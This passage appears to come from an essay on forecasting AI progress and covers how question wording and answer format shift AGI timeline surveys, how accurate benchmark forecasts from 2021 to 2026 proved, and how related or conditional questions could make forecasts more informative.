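The forecasters in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* were told to interpret their definition "in spirit" and not "as is". This avoids strange edge cases, and the reader at least knows how the forecasters approached the definition. However, each forecaster has to decide what the spirit is, and the same people might give a different date if they had to apply the definition literally.

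### How wording moves the answer

Small changes in wording can move survey dates by decades. In the 2023 edition of Katja Grace and colleagues' survey, AI researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for full automation of every occupation was 2116. The two dates should be close, since a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes only the 2116 date as evidence that experts are more cautious than AI companies, though someone could quote the 2047 date to argue the opposite.

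The format of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

LEAP had this problem with a question that described three scenarios for 2030, each covering writing among other things. In the "slow" scenario, models write respectable short stories but their novels need heavy human rewriting. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The institute first reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. After critics objected, *Introducing LEAP*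 changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose it.

A share of votes is not a probability. Suppose 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. If p is the chance of rapid progress, the expected share of votes is

v = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)

A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 5% chance would predict a share of 14%, and a predicted share of 23% would correspond to a chance of about 16%. The rapid-progress scenario also combines the novels with new cures for cancer and better software engineers than any human. A panellist could pick it as the best match even if no AI had written a good novel, so forecasts on this question give little information about when one will.

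### How accurate the forecasts have been

The best evidence on accuracy comes from benchmarks, where the result is a number that someone would publish anyway. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on two of them: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and MATH, which uses problems from school mathematics contests. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, reports that forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. On MATH they expected about 13% and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt's own forecasts a year later were much better. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

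Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress in a larger 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
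| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The QuALITY result shows that how a question is set up can affect whether a forecast is too high or too low. Models did better than expected in this tournament, but the Metaculus forecast for QuALITY's hard subset was too high, on a leaderboard that the leading developers had ignored.

Across all the tournament's resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Combining forecasts helped a good deal, but even the combined forecasts didn't beat that rule. A reader can therefore check a benchmark forecast against the trend line, though hardly any trend line exists for long reports.

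Forecasts for 2025 were closer. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey conducted between November 2024 and January 2025 of 421 people, most of them interested in AI safety. The table shows the results as reported by Epoch AI. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80%.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
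|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

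Some of this accuracy was luck. For FrontierMath, respondents saw OpenAI's own score of about 25% for its o3 model, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's measurements, in which o3 had scored no higher than 18.7%. If they had seen the lower score, they might have forecast a lower result and been further off. OSWorld's operators changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the survey's starting score and the result don't measure quite the same thing.

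Some forecasts were too high and others too low. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of fast progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In a review of predictions for the same survey, Planned Obsolescence reports that forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

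LEAP's early results again suggest that experts underestimate progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so the advance was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

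In the spring of 2026, experts forecast that METR's longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

These early results exaggerate how often forecasters are too cautious. A forecast can be proved too low months before the deadline, as soon as a score exceeds it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Predictions that AI won't do something can also fail early. When *Hurtling through 2026* checked its ten predictions in August, the only one that had already failed was about how well AI could play Pokémon. A fair count isn't possible until all the questions from a survey are due.

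Forecasters usually make the opposite error on yes-or-no events. On Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record personal predictions, they tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, and the bias appeared to grow with the time until resolution. Those questions cover all subjects, but the pattern fits the difference between a score that rises by itself and an event that somebody has to bring about.

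An early or accurate forecast also doesn't necessarily express confidence in AI. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many who gave early dates also thought the milestone would mean little. The human baseline dated from 2024, many questions rewarded access to data, and one respondent noted that with enough entries, some system would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation, but the objections come from the respondents' own explanations.

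By July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity is not yet a clear win, but it came well before any group's median forecast date for a win. The finding depends on extrapolating from the 2024 baseline, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters that autumn.

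### What several questions show together

A question writer can spare readers much of the guesswork by asking several related questions. The simplest addition to "Will a system pass this test by 2028?" is "Will anyone publish the results of such a test by 2028?" If forecasters give 36% to the first and 40% to the second, they think a system has a 90% chance of passing if someone runs the test. The probability that a system has the ability could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, because the forecasts don't cover the 60% of cases without a test. Developers are more likely to enter strong systems, so the figure is probably below 90%. A panel could narrow the range by judging after the deadline whether the ability existed, even if nobody had tested it.

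Asking the question for several task lengths shows at what length forecasters expect models to fall short of humans. Suppose they give an 85% chance that models match humans on 2-hour reports and a 35% chance on 8-hour reports. If the judges are the same and money is set aside for both tests, the difference must come mainly from the length of the task. Without that money, it could come from doubt that anyone would pay for the 8-hour test.

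A forecast of AGI depends heavily on the question's resolution criteria. In about July 2026, Metaculus's median date was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for its stricter question on general AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. News reports could call any of these a forecast of AGI. *Forecasting AGI* collects and compares many such questions, which is more informative than quoting one. But matching dates don't confirm each other if the criteria differ. A trader on *AGI When?* noted that the forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus were both 2030, "with different definitions though".

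For writing, a set of forecasts could combine blind comparisons with analysts' reports, blind submissions to a conference, and the share of a publisher's manuscripts that editors accept without knowing who wrote them. If a new model moves all three forecasts, forecasters probably think it writes better. If only one moves, the reason is more likely specific to that test. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* suggests adding economic measures, such as AI's share of the inputs to GDP, because anyone can check them each year.

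Conditional questions can address the time between a test result and real use. Metaculus has asked how many months will pass between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the forecast was once 42.2 months. *Benchmark Gap #1* asked about a similar delay for language skills. A version for reports could read: "If an AI system wins at least half of its blind comparisons with analysts on 8-hour market reports, how many months will pass before three of the ten largest market research firms say that AI drafts most of their reports?" Forecasters can answer this without agreeing on when the system will arrive.

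Such a question can't be scored until the condition is met, which weakens forecasters' incentive to think about it. Adding its median to the median date for the test can also mislead, because the delay may depend on the date. Firms may need years to adapt if the ability arrives in 2027, but they might already have everything in place if it arrives in 2035. Still, the delay deserves its own forecast. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual results, but AI companies' revenue was almost twice what respondents expected.
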